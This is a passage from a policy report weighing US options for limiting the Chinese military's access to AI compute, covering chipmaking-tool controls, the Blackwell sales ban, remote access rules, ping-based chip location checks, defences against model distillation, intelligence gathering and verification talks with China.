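A common objection is that China will replace the foreign tools with its own. CSET found that Chinese toolmakers steadily gained market share in 2025, particularly in machines that deposit, etch and clean layers of material. Lithography, the printing step, remains one of their weakest areas, which supports IFP's focus on immersion machines. The controls will probably be less effective for memory, because making high-bandwidth memory requires etching and filling thousands of vertical connections through each chip in the stack, and Chinese toolmakers are improving at etching and deposition.

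These controls would take years to affect military training. IFP thinks that tighter rules on tools and chips could give the United States well over 100 times as much compute as China, compared with about ten times now. But those rules can't remove the roughly 3 million H100-equivalents already in China. If that stock stayed the same, the United States would need 300 million H100-equivalents to have 100 times as much, and a Chinese run on 10,000 H100s would still use only 0.3 per cent of China's compute. China would fall much further behind the frontier, because the largest runs grow with American compute. Medium-sized military runs would become difficult only after many of today's chips had worn out.

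### Chip sales and remote access

The AI OVERWATCH Act, another of the three measures, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. BIS already presumes that it will refuse such sales, so the law would change little at first. It would mainly stop a president from allowing them as part of a deal. Senate Democrats pressed President Trump on this when he met Xi Jinping in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The ban would leave American negotiators with less to offer. Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that it would not end the case-by-case licences for the H200.

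IFP also wants Congress and BIS to close the gaps that let China get more compute than it makes. The November rule addresses two of them by requiring licences for large-scale remote access and giving chip factories fewer ways to show that a customer's design is exempt. McGuire points out that the controls also don't cover sales to Chinese companies inside the United States. Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur, was a main supplier to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of diverting chips.

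The Megaspeed case also shows how hard the rules are to enforce. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, with no customers and no experience running data centres. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, then raised and spent billions of dollars on AI chips. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. McGuire concludes that the government can't leave enforcement to companies. But BIS would struggle to take over because its resources are "extremely constrained", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

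The November rule will add to the work of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), because exporters now need licences for five more countries. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule instead of BIS, according to the bureau. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this happen before. Companies can propose changes until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the compute threshold to be one of the main subjects.

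New licence requirements also strain diplomatic relations. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore's government defended the country as a "trusted international business hub" and began discussing the details with Washington. A country that faces new requirements has less reason to help American investigators, who need local records to trace diverted chips.

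None of these rules can take computing power away from a PLA unit that already has a server. They work mainly by slowing the Chinese companies whose models the PLA uses. Nvidia has compared its chips to jetliners and pickup trucks, civilian products that armed forces can also buy. The comparison is fair for sixteen chips, but not for the 640,000 that a frontier training run would need.

### Licensed sales

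Supporters of licensed sales want China to buy American chips that are good but not the best, so that Chinese developers keep writing software for Nvidia's platform and Chinese chipmakers lose customers. Washington could then threaten to cut off a market that depends on American chips. The policy also brings in revenue.

Selling chips to China to keep it dependent on American suppliers hasn't worked so far. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) found in February 2026 that H200 sales didn't appear to be changing China's drive to build its own AI industry. Beijing has since held back most of the chips. Castro, the think-tank president quoted earlier, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang would answer that years of restrictions convinced Beijing it couldn't rely on American suppliers. That is plausible, but it also means a new offer to sell won't easily restore the dependence.

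Dependence also gives Washington less power over a military than over a company. A company that wants to keep up has to buy new chips every year or two. A military laboratory with sixteen H200s can use them for years after the sales stop, and it keeps every model it has trained.

Renting out chips avoids some of these problems. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2025 report recommended a licence exception that would let Chinese customers rent powerful AI chips through the cloud instead of taking delivery of them. The provider would know how much compute each customer used and could end the service. The PLA wouldn't put secret data on such a system, but a Chinese company could use it to train a model that the PLA later downloaded. The US government chose to restrict large-scale renting in November.

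### Location verification

Location verification is meant to expose a chip's owner who claims, for example, that it is in Malaysia when it is in China. In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed five kinds of check: physical inspections, inspections by post or video, inventory software, and ways for the chip to locate itself. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four of their requirements, which were to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, as Feldgoise explains in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*.

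In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

**maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2**

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 45 milliseconds. Its owner could delay the reply but not speed it up. The check is weaker near a border, because network traffic takes detours and a chip in northern Vietnam might reply about as fast as one in southern China.

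CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of physical inspections and ping-based checks. Inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. CSET recommends ping-based checks, with a small number of inspections to follow up suspicious results.

Even a few inspections can expose a large diversion. When Nvidia counted the chips at Megaspeed's sites, more than a third of those Megaspeed had imported were missing. An inspector who asked to see ten chips picked at random from the import records would have had a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Small diversions are harder to detect, because if sixteen chips were missing from a site with 10,000, an inspector who asked to see 100 would have only a 15 per cent chance of noticing.

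The Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. In July 2026 Congress moved to include it and two other bills in the defence bill, so it is presumably the third chip measure in the December text.

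Joseph Hoefer argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) that the proposal wasn't viable and could do more harm than good. CSET's assessment answers the claim about viability well, though Feldgoise accepts that ping-based checks have "serious limitations". Nvidia objects to anything that resembles a back door or a kill switch. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text rules out requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area. It adds that companies could also choose periodic audits for data centres with no internet connection.

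Military computers are often on closed networks, so a smuggled chip in a PLA laboratory would not respond to a location check. BIS would learn that the chip had disappeared and could investigate the seller, but it wouldn't learn where the chip was. The checks could therefore put some of the PLA's suppliers out of business, but they wouldn't locate chips the PLA already has. They also don't apply to Huawei's chips.

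BIS needs to know more than the location of the chips that Nvidia legally sells to China. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes checks on a chip's location, its user and its use. A ping from an H200 in Beijing could confirm that the chip was in the right city, but it could not show whether the chip was answering shoppers' questions or planning military missions.

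### Distillation and open weights

Distillation needs few chips. By the formula used throughout this report, training a 70-billion-parameter model on a million answers from an American model, each 2,000 tokens long, takes 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or a day and a half on sixteen H100s. The hard part for a laboratory is collecting the answers without the American company noticing.

IFP wants the US government to help companies notice suspicious accounts. Companies could share information about these accounts, but they worry that cooperating with competitors would break antitrust law. IFP recommends official guidance to reassure them and a law to protect them. It also wants Congress to strengthen the proposed Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. A company sued for sharing information could probably use the bill's current protection only after a long and expensive exchange of evidence.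 IFP wants courts to dismiss such lawsuits promptly.

The estimate that stopping distillation would add seven months to the US lead comes from American industry, which has an interest in a high figure. China's government rejects the accusation that Chinese companies have distilled American models, in a statement translated by CSET. Tighter security would also inconvenience honest customers who send many requests. IFP points out that chip controls make distillation less useful. A small model learns less from a large one than a bigger model would, so a laboratory with few chips gains less.

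The PLA would be affected only later, through weaker Chinese models. It would keep every model it had already downloaded.

The same limit applies to restrictions on open weights, because companies can't recall a model after releasing it. Some in industry also oppose such restrictions, and IFP mentions a letter organised by Nvidia that defended open-weight models as a benefit to science. American policy has moved towards openness. The November rule removed the Biden administration's export classification for model weights, although that classification had never covered models whose weights were already public.

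A new restriction on American open-weight models would now have very little effect on the PLA, whose tenders mostly name DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that only Beijing could restrict. It would make more sense if American companies were about to release open-weight models much better than the Chinese ones.

### Intelligence on foreign compute

Intelligence agencies can look for military computing directly, without China's permission. IFP wants the National Security Agency, the CIA and the FBI to set up a joint organisation focused on Chinese technology. Its targets would include regulators, laboratory executives, lead researchers, companies' computer systems and chipmakers. Analysts would have access to all the raw material from informants and intercepted signals, not just what their own agency collected. IFP also recommends hiring private AI specialists to help interpret the material.

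A separate recommendation is for agencies to track large quantities of foreign compute roughly as they track nuclear material. They would combine informants and intercepts with satellite images, heat measurements and chip supply chain records. IFP wants a classified presidential memorandum to start the work on Chinese technology. The public can't know how much of this the agencies already do.

IFP doesn't estimate the cost, but assigning skilled analysts to AI would take them away from other subjects. A more serious problem is that agencies probably won't find sixteen-chip sites, and probably won't learn who uses a large data centre unless they have informants or intercepted messages.

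Intelligence would help more if the people who enforce export controls could use it. The US-China Commission recommended an intelligence unit inside the Bureau of Industry and Security and rewards for private citizens who report violations. A dealer's employee in Hong Kong might know which shipment went to a military university and would be safer reporting it than an engineer on a Chinese base would be.

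### Talks and joint work on verification

IFP proposed that the United States and China start by agreeing on guidelines for the risks of rapid AI progress, at an AI risk dialogue they had planned for September 2026. They would also discuss which verification technologies they might accept and whether to inspect each other directly or use a third party. Chinese and American companies had already signed the same set of voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in 2024.

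The technology needs work before either government could rely on it. IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification. It wants government, companies and charities to build test clusters. A single rack of modern chips can cost over $3 million. In one proposed competition, teams would sign mock agreements, run real AI work on clusters of under a megawatt, and win prizes for cheating without being caught or for catching others. This would test the technology much harder than the laboratory experiments on power sensors did.

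China could use talks to gain time or to seek looser chip controls, which is a good reason not to offer chips in exchange for meetings. The research costs little compared with the data centres it might cover, and the United States could use much of it at home. But the talks are about large-scale AI development, so even a successful agreement would probably leave a PLA laboratory free to fine-tune DeepSeek.

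### Where the options conflict

The table compares the options by their likely effects on the compute available to China and on what outsiders know about it.

| Option | China's compute | Outsiders' knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter controls on tools and memory | Much less growth, mostly after several years | Probably worse, as factories switch to Chinese tools |
| No legal chip sales | Less | Worse, as smuggled and Chinese chips replace legal ones |
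| Licensed sales with location checks | More | Better, but not about who uses the chips |
| Renting chips abroad | More, until the provider ends the service | Better, if providers share their records |
| Location checks in other countries | Somewhat less smuggling | Better about sellers, little about military sites |
| Defences against distillation | No change, but weaker models | No change |
| Intelligence | No direct change | Better |

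Estimates of China's chip stock at the end of 2025 show how much less outsiders know about chips that weren't legally imported. The top of the 90 per cent range is 1.4 times the bottom for legal imports, twice the bottom for Chinese-made chips, and more than five times the bottom for smuggled chips. Legal imports are easier to estimate partly because Nvidia has to report its sales to investors, while Huawei doesn't.

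If the United States sold China 600,000 H200s with working location checks, China's stock of chips would grow by a fifth, and a frontier training run would need 18 per cent of that stock instead of 21. Washington would know roughly where the new chips were, but not whether the PLA was using them, so the sale would be a poor trade if the purpose is to watch the military.

IFP's package contains a related conflict, because its register of American chips would cover nearly all AI chips only if the controls on tools kept China's own production very small. If Chinese production grew, the register would miss a growing share of the chips that matter most. A government that tightens the controls on tools therefore also needs better intelligence about Chinese factories, which IFP recommends.

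The package may also both help and hurt diplomacy. IFP argues that a longer lead would give Washington more leverage in talks. But under Mark Daley's argument about arms control, a country that expects its lead to be decisive has little reason to accept limits. Beijing may also be less willing to discuss inspections with a government that is cutting off its supply of chipmaking machines. The United States and the Soviet Union reached arms agreements despite their rivalry, but each had weapons that the other wanted to limit.

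IFP's best case is a lead of over two years, which looks optimistic. The present lead is eight months, and stopping distillation would add seven. Chip and tool controls would have to add more than nine months, but IFP expects them to add "several". A long lead also wouldn't permanently keep a particular ability from a military. IFP notes that the compute needed to train a model of a given quality may be falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a 90-day training run that needs 10,000 H100s now would need 100 two years from now. At the threefold rate used earlier for hidden sites, it would need about 1,100.
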